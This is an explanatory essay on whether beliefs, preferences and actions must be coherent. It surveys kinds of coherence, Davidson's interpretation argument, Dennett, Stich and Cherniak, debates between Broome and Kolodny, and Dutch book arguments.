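# Is coherence a requirement for any system that models the world and acts on it?

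## What does it mean for a system to be coherent, and in what sense might it have to be?

A system is coherent when its beliefs, preferences and actions fit together according to stated rules. Contradictory beliefs break such a rule, and so does a plan that omits steps the planner thinks are necessary to reach the goal. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that a mind has to be coherent to think or act well, and a few go further and hold that a thoroughly incoherent system does not really have beliefs or goals. Others regard coherence as an ideal that nobody reaches, or as a side effect of getting things right. Whether people, animals, institutions or machines have to be coherent depends a good deal on which rules are meant and what "have to" means.

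The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, yet does not intend to get on it. Each of these states may be reasonable on its own, but together they are incoherent, and an onlooker can see this without knowing whether she needs groceries. People with opposing views can also recognize the same incoherence. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will both think him confused, though they would tell him to give up different beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of incoherence structural irrationality. They contrast it with a failure to respond to reasons, such as betting one's life savings on a horse, which need not involve any conflict between one's attitudes.

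### Five kinds of coherence

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. If Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself cannot fly, his beliefs are inconsistent. Some philosophers also require a person to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, but infinitely many trivial things follow from any belief, and it is hard to see why she should believe them all. Even requiring only consistency raises a problem, known as the preface paradox. An author believes every claim in her book but also believes, and writes in the preface, that the book surely contains an error. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet holding them seems reasonable. Philosophers still disagree about whether she has good reason to be incoherent or is not incoherent in any sense that matters.

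Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8 in rain. Credences have probabilistic coherence if they obey the axioms of probability, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out as follows, with Ω standing for the set of all possibilities:

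- Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every A.
- Normalization: P(Ω) = 1.
- Finite additivity: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both occur.

Exactly one of rain and no rain will occur, so the credences in the two must add up to 1. A person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain is slightly incoherent.

For preferences, the two basic rules are transitivity and completeness. Write A ≾ B to mean that the agent finds B at least as desirable as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) then gives the rules in this form:

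- Transitivity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C.
- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≾ B or B ≾ A. If both hold, the agent is exactly indifferent.

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates transitivity, which most, but not all, decision theorists accept as a rule. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that if speed stands out when one compares the first of three cars with the second, safety when one compares the second with the third, and beauty when one compares the first with the third, there is no reason why the three preferences should be transitive. John Broome, who defends transitivity, replies that a full description of each car should include whatever matters about it, so that its desirability does not depend on which car it is compared with.

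Completeness is more doubtful. A person may have no preference between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, yet not be indifferent, because adding a small bonus to one side (a library card for each new reader, say) would not make her prefer it. This is called a preferential gap. Many philosophers don't consider such gaps irrational, because they think rationality governs the judgments a person makes but doesn't require her to make one about everything. Most decision theorists require only that she could fill her gaps without breaking the other rules. Some economists, however, define a preference as just a disposition to choose, which makes every agent's preferences complete, because an agent who faces a choice ends up doing something. An observer who knows only a system's choices can therefore judge its preferences complete by definition alone.

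Actions can also fail to agree with beliefs and preferences, as with the shopper and her bike. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard test is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella; the numbers here are added for illustration. Suppose that someone values staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 7, and getting wet at 0. Her credence in rain is 0.4. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, since she stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. She should therefore take it, and if she doesn't, her action does not fit her own beliefs and values. If her credence in rain were below 0.3,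 she should leave it.

Decision theorists derive the values in such a sum from preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive to her as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, so is Bangkok's utility. The choice of scale is arbitrary: 1, 4 and 5 would do as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy some further principles, one can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utilities, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences. Much of the later argument about coherence is over whether a capable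 system's preferences must have that pattern.

Finally, coherence can apply over time. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes on the economics of choice, gives the example of a person who picks salad for next Monday but a burger for today. This violates the standard theory, in which a person multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed fraction for each period she must wait. Postponing both meals by the same amount shrinks their values by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. For credences, the usual rule is conditionalization, which says that on learning something, a person should move to the credence she previously had on the supposition that it was true. Rules for coherence over time are more contested than rules for a single moment, and some philosophers deny that there are any for belief. Such rules also seem to presuppose an agent that keeps some of its concerns. The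 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for someone too fragmented to have lasting concerns.

Francis Heylighen, in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Coherence* (1998), argues that coherence takes more than consistency, because any set of unrelated facts is consistent, and asks that beliefs also connect with and support one another. Neta (2014), in *Coherence*, argues that nobody can define the coherence that rationality requires without using the notion of rationality. If he is right, "rationality requires coherence" is less informative than it appears, so anyone who claims that a system must be coherent has reason to name the particular rule they mean.

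### Accuracy, reliability and goals

A coherent set of beliefs can be badly wrong. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), imagine someone who gives a 99% probability to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view, and by one estimate the resulting delay in treatment led to some 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does not is incoherent, since her probabilities add up to 100.9%, but she is far closer to the truth and would have started the treatment programme. Psychologists call the fit between judgments and the world correspondence. Dunwoody, in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009), reports Kenneth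 Hammond's claim that researchers' verdicts on human competence depend on whether they choose coherence or correspondence as the standard.

Reliability is also different from coherence. Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2022), describes a car buyer who chooses the cheaper of two cars unless their prices differ by less than $1,000. In that case she chooses the one with the higher safety rating, ignoring differences of one star or less. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. She picks A over B and B over C on safety, and C over A on price. She would make the same three choices tomorrow, so her rule is reliable, but those choices form a cycle. Her rule is probably still a better way to buy a car than always taking the cheapest, which would never produce a cycle.

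Coherence is also different from having goals. An encyclopaedia can be free of contradictions without having any goals. The shopper has the goal of buying groceries but pursues it incoherently. Coherence also places few limits on what a system's goals can be. A person can pursue a monstrous end with consistent beliefs, transitive preferences and well-chosen means.

### Four readings of "required"

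The claim that a system must be coherent can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

On the constitutive reading, an incoherent system has no beliefs or aims. Alex Worsnip has proposed a moderate version, in which having an attitude involves some disposition to revise it when one becomes fully aware that it clashes with one's other attitudes. If the shopper is fully aware that she must leave now, has no intention of leaving and feels no pull to change anything, then arguably she does not intend to go shopping. Possible counterexamples include people who knowingly fail to intend what they think they ought to do, and people who accept some contradictions on principle because they hold an unorthodox theory of logic.

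On the instrumental reading, incoherence leads to avoidable losses. The best-known arguments for this are the Dutch book and the money pump. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to an agent with incoherent credences but together lose money whatever happens. A money pump does similar damage through trades to an agent with incoherent preferences. How much this matters in practice depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent, because someone or something has to impose the loss. Arkes and colleagues accept that coherence helps in particular environments, where it serves an end such as fairness or survival, but deny that it is a universal benchmark.

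Another, selective reading is that whatever process produces capable systems, whether evolution, competition or training, produces coherent ones. Heylighen's page in the Principia Cybernetica Web gives a simple version: an organism with contradictory rules for action will hesitate, and hesitation probably lowers its chances of survival. The selective claim could be false even if incoherence is harmful, because removing the incoherence might put a system at a greater disadvantage than tolerating it.

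On the normative reading, one ought to be coherent. Daoust (2020) states two of the disputed rules: a person who believes p does not believe not-p, and a person whose credence in p is X has credence 1 − X in not-p. Broome is convinced that we ought to follow rules like these but has no satisfactory argument for it. Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent as such.

A duty of coherence can seem to turn bad beliefs into obligations. In one example, an environmental activist named Ava believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe they ought to do, then it requires Ava to intend to kill everyone. Broome and others avoid this by treating the rule as a ban on having the belief without the intention, so Ava can satisfy it by dropping the belief. It is still unclear why that combination should matter. Philosophers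 have suggested that coherence is necessary for being an agent, for governing oneself or for being intelligible to others. Critics reply either that it is not necessary for these things or that people do not always have reason to want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal so far clearly avoids both objections.

The constitutive and normative readings are also hard to combine. If it is strictly impossible to be incoherent, then a rule against incoherence forbids nothing, and some philosophers conclude that there is no such rule.

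Each of the four readings can be stronger or weaker, depending on how exact the coherence must be and how much of the system it must cover. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain add up to 1.01 instead of 1, while credences of 0.9 in each add up to 1.8. An argument that an excess of 0.8 is disastrous may give no reason to worry about an excess of 0.01. Coherence can also be limited to part of a system. An accountant can keep a client's books free of contradiction while her opinions about diet clash with her opinions about medicine. It seems much easier to show that a system must be roughly coherent about the task in hand than that it must be exactly coherent throughout.

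### A strong thesis and its opposite

Williams (2025), in *The Recursive Coherence Principle*, defends a claim near the demanding end: "a system is not intelligent unless it preserves coherence across its own reasoning transitions". The paper is a single-author preprint, better read as a statement of the view than as evidence for it. Williams applies the claim to humans, artificial intelligence and institutions, and he counts any system that fails as unintelligent rather than partially intelligent. He calls a chain of reasoning steps coherent if the relations that gave each concept its meaning survive the whole chain. This differs from all five kinds of coherence above. The chain fails if a concept loses its connection to the rest, if a step makes later steps uninterpretable, or if the reasoning ends up contradicting itself. Only the last of these is also a failure of ordinary logical consistency.

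In support, Williams compares coherence to a conserved quantity in physics and lists failures that he takes to be symptoms of its loss, including invented facts in the output of language models, rationalization in people and mission drift in institutions. These failures do occur, but a language model might invent a fact simply because it lacks the information, so the list does not show that lost coherence is the cause. The examples are also hard to reconcile with his all-or-nothing verdict. If rationalizing under stress is a loss of coherence, and a loss of coherence makes a system unintelligent, then people are unintelligent, and it is unclear what use the word has. Requiring only approximate coherence would avoid this result, but it would remove most of the thesis's force.

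The opposite extreme is the view that coherence is only a by-product of success. On this view, the evidence never adequately supports both a claim and its denial, so a person who believes only what her evidence supports will not hold contradictory beliefs, even if she never checks for contradictions. According to Thorstad, critics of coherence requirements hold that, for reasoners without limits, these requirements are true or mostly true but derive from others, such as the requirement to believe what the evidence supports.

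The argument works well for flat contradictions but less well for matters of degree. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in some claim, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its denial. A person with 0.61 in the claim and 0.4 in the denial has two credences that the evidence permits, but they add up to 1.01. She followed the evidence and is still incoherent, so coherence seems to require something more. Defenders of the by-product view can reply that evidence never permits such a choice, or that in these cases it supports a range rather than an exact number. Neither reply is obviously right, though an error of 0.01 is weak grounds for concluding that coherence matters independently.

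Both sides expect a reasoner without limits to be coherent or nearly so, and they disagree mostly about why. The disagreement becomes practical when the reasoner has limited time and memory. Defenders of coherence hold that such a reasoner should be as coherent as it can manage, but in Thorstad's example of a car buyer, a better way of choosing makes the buyer's choices less coherent.

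## Is coherence part of having beliefs and aims at all?

The best-known argument that a system must be coherent to have beliefs and aims at all comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He held that we can credit a creature with beliefs and desires only if most of them fit together, so a creature whose attitudes mostly clashed would not have any. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, reports that most philosophers accept some such link between thought and rationality. But Davidson's own influence has waned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, and philosophers now mostly take up his work on particular issues.

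### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked how we could understand a stranger's speech without a dictionary or any knowledge of her culture, a task he called radical interpretation. He thought that understanding anyone's speech involves it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* notes. The interpreter begins with the sentences that the stranger holds true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter can know that she holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. If she assents to a sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, it may mean "That's a rabbit". But if she mistakes every rabbit for a small dog, it may mean "That's a small dog". Her assent depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

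Actions raise the same difficulty. A man who takes an umbrella may think rain likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think it unlikely and hate getting wet. Davidson admired a solution by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s. Offer the man two gambles:

- Gamble 1: $1,000 if it rains, a kick if it doesn't.
- Gamble 2: a kick if it rains, $1,000 if it doesn't.

Let p be his credence in rain, m the value he gives to the money and k the value he gives to the kick. If he is indifferent between the gambles, then pm + (1 − p)k = pk + (1 − p)m, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(m − k) = 0. He doesn't value the money and the kick equally, so p must be 1/2. An observer can use this one credence to measure how much the man values other things, and then use those values to measure his other credences. But the method works only if his choices are coherent. If his preferences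 form a cycle, no assignment of values fits them. Davidson concluded that anyone who attributes even one exact credence to a person is making a large claim about the whole pattern of that person's choices.

Davidson had tested versions of Ramsey's theory on people for several years. In one experiment, he and Merrill Carlsmith had each person choose between every pair in a small set of options, then repeat the same choices over a series of sessions. The options were too complicated for people to remember their earlier choices, and the experimenters paid nothing until the end, so there was no reward to learn from. People's choices nevertheless grew steadily more consistent, and after six sessions nobody had more than a few cycles left. When Davidson pooled all the sessions and treated the option a person chose more often from each pair as their real preference, the cycles almost vanished.

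He took this to show how easily an observer can find a coherent pattern in someone's choices and explain the rest as slips. But an observer who is willing to treat every choice that doesn't fit as a slip will find almost anyone coherent, and some of that coherence will come from the observer's interpretation.

Davidson called the interpreter's assumption the principle of charity, which he adapted from a maxim about translation by W. V. Quine. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's attitudes are largely coherent and that her beliefs about her surroundings are largely true. Ludwig accepts the assumption of coherence but doubts that Davidson justified the assumption that her beliefs are largely true. To justify it, Davidson would have to show that any possible interpreter could correctly understand any speaker from public evidence, and it is not obvious that language guarantees this. Someone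 deceived by a demon about everything around her might still reason perfectly well. Ludwig's objection doesn't affect the case for coherence, which doesn't depend on the claim about truth.

### From attributing beliefs to having them

Davidson also claimed that coherence is part of what beliefs are, not just something observers have to look for. *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004) gives the example of the belief that it is about to rain. If this belief had no tendency to make a person who wanted to stay dry carry an umbrella, there would be much less reason to count it as that belief. The belief would also be hard to recognize in someone who thought that whenever it rains it pours but did not expect it to pour. In a similar example from Ludwig, a person who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space in them,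 and much else. If she lacks enough of these beliefs, it is unclear whether she has a belief about a gun.

The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. To make sense of what someone does, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because her behaviour alone reveals neither.
2. What makes a state the belief that it is about to rain, and not some other belief or none, is largely its connections with her other attitudes and with what she does.
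3. If most of those connections failed, nothing would make it that belief.
4. So anyone who has beliefs and desires has largely coherent ones.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as treating beliefs as "constructs" of our theories of interpretation, which we use to make behaviour intelligible. On that view, if no interpreter could ever have grounds to attribute a belief to someone, the person doesn't have it. The argument is less convincing to someone who thinks beliefs are brain states that exist whether or not anybody can make sense of them. She can agree that a thoroughly incoherent person would baffle us and still say that the person has beliefs. Ludwig answers that attributing them would be pointless, because it would explain nothing the person did. That is a good reason not to attribute beliefs to the person,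 but a weaker reason to conclude that the person has none.

A different worry is that the argument excludes too many creatures. Davidson thought that any single belief needs a dense network of other beliefs, that only very rich behaviour could justify attributing such a network, and that only creatures with language behave richly enough. On this view, a dog barking up an oak does not believe that there is a cat in the tree. Nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it thinks of a cat or of a furry quadruped with pointed ears. But Davidson conceded that this argument was inconclusive, and Ludwig thinks its main problem is the claim that only speech is rich enough. Most philosophers think that some animals without language have beliefs. If they are right, the coherence that belief requires must be a kind that these animals can show by how they act.

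### Room for ordinary irrationality

Davidson knew from experience that a rational person can be badly mistaken. One warm afternoon at Princeton, he walked into his neighbour's house, thinking it was his own, which was in the same row. He found the neighbour's wife there, which would not have been unusual in his own house, and thought it exceptionally kind of her to offer him a drink. He noticed that the furniture was in different places and some of it was new, and supposed that his wife had been busy. He realized his mistake only when he saw that the stairs and the fireplace were on the wrong sides.

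Each of his explanations fitted what he already believed. But he also thought that someone who has to keep inventing odd explanations should start considering other ones. He hadn't done so, which made him incoherent by his own standards, although he wasn't aware of it at the time. An observer can describe the mistake only because so many of his other beliefs and actions made sense. He knew what houses, wives and drinks were, and he sat down in what he took to be his own chair.

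Davidson concludes that no factual belief is irrational by itself. If a man buys a lottery ticket and believes it will win, we call his belief absurd because we assume he knows the odds. If he had inside information, the belief might be sensible.

A person who knowingly acts against his own judgment is harder to explain. Davidson discusses a man who goes back to a park to return a branch to where he found it, although he thinks that, all things considered, he should not go. The man's wish to put the branch back gives him some reason to go, but he thinks other reasons outweigh it. The wish also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he thinks best, though it gives him no reason to reject that principle. One mental state has therefore caused another without justifying it.

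One person's mental state can cause another person's action without being a reason for it. If I grow a flower in the hope that you will come into my garden, my hope causes your visit, but you come in to see the flower. Davidson suggested that a single mind can be divided in a similar way into overlapping parts, each more coherent than the whole. This is a form of what other writers call fragmentation, in which a mind has separate sets of beliefs that it uses in different situations. It lets Davidson explain how someone can hold inconsistent beliefs, but he admitted that it conflicts with the principle of charity, and could say only that the matter was one of degree. If an interpreter may add a division wherever he finds a contradiction, the coherence requirement rules out very little.

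Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, objects that even the parts of a mind need not be rational. He describes possible modules, or specialized mental components, that are irrational enough to challenge the principle of charity. A defender of Davidson could reply that the states of such a module are not beliefs, but to avoid arguing in a circle, the defender would need a reason other than the principle itself.

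### How much incoherence is too much?

Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. In his terms, we take the intentional stance when we predict what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting reasonably on them. In Ludwig's illustration, working out from physics where a man's body will be at noon tomorrow would be practically impossible, but we can make a good guess if we know that he intends to meet us for lunch at the faculty club.

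In his essay "Real Patterns", Dennett compared beliefs to a pattern in noisy data. He argued that a pattern is really there if describing the data using it takes less information than listing every item. Suppose a woman's diary implies, for each of 100 days, whether she will be at her office. If she does as it implies on 95 days, an observer can describe her movements by giving the diary and the five exceptions. If she does so on only 50, the list of exceptions is so long that using the diary makes the description no shorter. On this view, a system can be quite incoherent and still have beliefs and desires, as long as attributing them to it makes its behaviour easier to predict.

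Stephen Stich thinks that rationality is the wrong standard. On his account, saying that someone believes it is raining means roughly that she is in a state like the one that would lead us to say "It is raining". We are forgetful and inconsistent ourselves, so we have no trouble attributing beliefs to people who share our faults. Christopher Cherniak keeps rationality as a condition but asks for much less of it. A believer need only make some of the inferences that would serve its desires and remove some of its inconsistencies. A stronger condition would exclude every human, partly because checking a large set of beliefs for consistency takes far too long.

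A gambler called Tom believes that a coin is fair and that its tosses don't affect one another. After five heads in a row, he becomes convinced that tails is due and bets on it. Davidson, Cherniak and Stich would all say that Tom has beliefs, but for different reasons. Davidson can treat this as a lapse by someone who otherwise knows what coins are and bets on the outcome he expects. Cherniak would say that Tom makes enough of the right inferences, and Stich would say that we recognize the feeling that tails is due.

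Tom's confusion could spread further. He might want to win, expect tails and bet on heads. He might give his winnings to strangers while saying that he means to keep them, deny that coins have sides, and be just as confused about everything else. At some point all three would stop attributing beliefs to him, though Stich's reason would be that Tom had become too unlike us.

Stich and Davidson disagree more about unfamiliar minds. Following Cherniak, Stich imagines people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. One such person, Una, might solve a difficult logical problem at a glance but need all afternoon to get from "It is cold and wet" to "It is cold". Stich concludes that there is no set of inferences that every thinker must be able to make. Ludwig replies that Una's beliefs need not be inconsistent, so she is not a counterexample to the claim that beliefs must be largely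 coherent. He also doubts that she would have our concept of "and" if she couldn't recognize such a simple inference. This second reply is persuasive for "and", but few inferences are so closely tied to a single concept, so it supports only a small core of compulsory inferences.

Una also raises a problem for Stich. She may be more coherent than Tom was at the start, but he is more like us, so judging by similarity to ourselves would make it easier to attribute beliefs to him. That may well be how people judge one another, but it is an awkward test of whether a system has beliefs, because the answer depends on who is judging.

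Some psychologists have argued from experiments that people are not rational at all. In one task, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked to turn over as few cards as possible to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right choice is E and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule, but many people turn over E and 5. Ludwig points out that psychologists can call this a mistake only if they assume that the participants understood the instructions and were trying to follow them, and to assume this is already to treat them as largely coherent. The reply is fair, but it means that no experiment of this kind could count against the thesis. Davidson accepted this, saying that whether a creature with thoughts is in general rational is not an empirical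 question.

For the same reason, the argument supports requiring a system to be mostly coherent, but not fully coherent. A belief stops being that belief only when most of its connections fail, and a single contradiction leaves most of them in place. Ludwig thinks there is no sharp cutoff, because "agent" is a vague word. Davidson denied that there is a definite list of principles a thinker must follow. Neither gives a reason to doubt that someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain has credences, even though they add up to 1.01.

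Davidson thought every thinker implicitly accepts the principles of decision theory, including transitivity, but one of his own examples makes this doubtful. A person can rent a large house for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 or a small one for $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each time the extra space costs only a little more. She also prefers the small to the large, because $400 is too much extra. Offered all three, she takes the large. Davidson thought it a mistake to try to argue her into accepting transitivity, since she already accepted it without knowing. Yet we can easily say what she prefers and why, so these are still recognizably preferences, even if the cycle is a fault. Davidson's argument makes it plausible that most of a creature's preferences must fit together, which is much weaker than requiring all of them to be transitive.

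### Is incoherence a fault of its own?

A person can therefore be incoherent and still have beliefs and aims, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with being incoherent. Suppose Lena believes she ought to have an operation but doesn't intend to have it. John Broome and Alex Worsnip hold that this combination breaks a requirement of coherence, whether or not the operation is a good idea. Neta calls a requirement wide-scope if it restricts combinations of attitudes, and narrow-scope if it applies to one attitude alone, as a ban on believing a contradiction does. Broome thinks all requirements of rationality are wide-scope, so Lena, like Ava, could satisfy this one by giving up her belief.

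Niko Kolodny denies that there is any such further requirement. If Lena has decisive reason to have the operation, her fault is that she fails to intend it. If she doesn't, her fault is that she believes she ought to have it. In both cases she is failing to respond to her reasons, and calling her incoherent adds nothing. She may still feel pressure to make up her mind. Kolodny's explanation is that if she believes she ought to have the operation, it will seem to her that there is reason to intend it.

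Worsnip replies that a person can respond correctly to her reasons and still be incoherent, because a well-founded belief can be false. In a variant of Lena's case, her test results, properly read, show that the risks of the operation outweigh the benefits, but an excellent specialist misreads them and tells her that she ought to have it. She has good reason to believe him, but the results in her hand are good reason not to have the operation, so she doesn't intend to. Her belief that she ought to have the operation and her lack of any intention to have it each fit the reasons that bear on them. The two still clash, and on Kolodny's account she has made no mistake that would explain why.

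Kolodny's defenders can answer that the specialist's advice is also a reason to have the operation, and that if it is strong enough to justify Lena's belief, it is strong enough to justify her intention. The counterexample fails if evidence about what one ought to do is always an equally strong reason to do it. But if reasons for action depend on the facts about the operation, anyone who trusts a good but mistaken adviser could end up in Lena's position. The second view seems at least as plausible, since we commonly say that a person who took bad advice had no good reason to do what she did.

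Neta finds a similar conflict in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Neta holds that her credence in heads should then be 1/3, because heads has come up in a third of the situations in which she has this experience. But she knew beforehand that they would wake her, so by conditionalization she should keep her earlier credence of 1/2. Neta concludes that both demands are genuine and that Beauty cannot meet both. If so, coherence over time requires something that following the evidence does not. But philosophers still disagree about which credence is correct, so the puzzle is weak evidence for a separate requirement.

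### Can coherence be defined without rationality?

The dispute would be easier to settle if someone could say what coherence is without mentioning rationality. Several philosophers have proposed formulas to measure the coherence of a set of claims, but Neta argues that none of them works. Tomoji Shogenji's formula divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two tosses of a fair coin, the claims "the first toss is heads" and "the second toss is heads" score 1/4 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2), which is 1. The claims "both tosses are heads" and "the second toss is heads" score 1/4 ÷ (1/4 × 1/2), which is 2. The two sets contain the same information, but by this formula the second is twice as coherent. Neta cites a proof by Luca Moretti and Ken Akiba that, for every formal measure proposed up to 2007, the score depends in this way on how the information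 is divided into claims.

Measures of this kind also leave out the attitude a person takes to the claims. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone can coherently have a credence of 0.999 that any given ticket will lose, but she can't coherently believe of each ticket that it will lose while believing that one will win.

Neta therefore defines coherence as compliance with all the wide-scope requirements of rationality, except those that merely follow from a narrow-scope one. For example, a rule against believing a contradiction implies a rule against believing it while also believing that tomorrow is Tuesday, but nobody would call breaking the second rule a failure of those beliefs to fit together. Particular rules of coherence are easy to state without mentioning rationality, as the axioms of probability show, but Neta's objections cast doubt on whether anything other than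 rationality unites them. The objections don't prove that a better formula is impossible.

Neta still has to identify the requirements of rationality that his definition refers to. He proposes to look for rules that, if broken, leave people relying on luck to avoid ruin, and he uses Dutch book arguments to find them. If those arguments fail, he will need another way to tell which rules belong to coherence.

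## Do incoherent beliefs carry a guaranteed cost?

Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Going by her credences, each ticket is worth 60 cents, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The bookmaker can arrange this knowing only her credences.

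Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that anyone whose credences break the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book of this kind. He mentioned it only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built on the idea in the 1930s.

### The theorem and its converse

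In the Dutch book argument, someone with a credence of q in a claim should consider a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true to be worth q dollars, and she should be willing to buy or sell it at that price. By the Dutch book theorem, if her prices violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which she is certain to lose money.

The proof gives the bookmaker a recipe for each axiom. If Maya's credence in something certain were only 0.9, he would buy a ticket on it from her for 90 cents and collect $1. For additivity, take two claims, A and B, that cannot both be true, and suppose that her credence in "A or B" is less than her credences in A and in B added together. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys from her a ticket on "A or B". If either claim turns out to be true, she collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither does, nobody pays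 anything. In every case, her result in dollars is the difference in price:

P(A or B) − P(A) − P(B)

This is negative, so she loses. If her credence in "A or B" is too high instead, he reverses each trade. The rain tickets are a special case in which "A or B" is certain.

A bookmaker can't do the same to coherent people, as John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955. Otherwise, the risk of a guaranteed loss would be no reason to be coherent. If a person's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. By her own credences, each bet has an expected value of zero, and because expected values add up, so does the whole set. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so there is no such set.

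The loss is proportional to the incoherence. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain would lose one cent on a pair of $1 tickets, and someone with 0.9 in each would lose 80 cents. But the bookmaker can raise the stakes, so even slight incoherence could be expensive for someone who accepts bets of any size.

### Bets before and after learning something

David Lewis devised a similar argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller first reported in print in 1973. Suppose that Maya's credences are now coherent and that she will hear a weather forecast tonight. She has a credence of 0.5 that it will predict rain and, on the supposition that it does, a credence of 0.8 that rain will come. By conditionalization she should move to 0.8 if the forecast predicts rain, but she plans to move only to 0.6. This afternoon the bookmaker sells her three tickets, each at a price she considers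 fair:

- For 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains.
- For 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if the forecast doesn't predict rain.
- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the forecast predicts rain.

She has spent 90 cents. If the forecast doesn't predict rain, she gets 80 cents back and loses 10 cents. If it does, she gets 20 cents from the third ticket and accepts 60 cents, her new price, from the bookmaker for a ticket that pays him $1 if it rains. That cancels her first ticket, so she has received 80 cents in all and again loses 10 cents.

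Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know Maya's plan in advance. If she had no plan and just reacted to the forecast, he wouldn't know which tickets to sell her. The argument therefore counts against planning to break the rule, but much less clearly against breaking it. It also assumes that the things she might learn don't overlap. Dmitri Gallow has shown that when they do, a bookmaker can exploit even someone who conditionalizes. Lewis's theorem covers only true evidence, but *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) gives a proof for evidence that may be false.

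Some sure losses over time also don't seem to reveal any fault. In an example from William Talbott, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten, she will be about 10% sure that she ate it on that date. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket today for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night, then buy it back next year for 10 cents. She would lose 89 cents, even though her credence is sensible on both dates.

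### What if she doesn't bet?

Maya can keep her money by refusing the tickets, and she may never meet a bookmaker able and willing to offer them. Her credences also expose her to a sure gain. If someone bought both tickets from her at 60 cents each, she would receive $1.20 and pay out $1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the Dutch book is to be coherent. But he also shows that a coherent person can make the same gain without risking the sure loss. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each outcome thinks each ticket is worth 50 cents, so she would sell both at 60 cents but would never buy both at that price.

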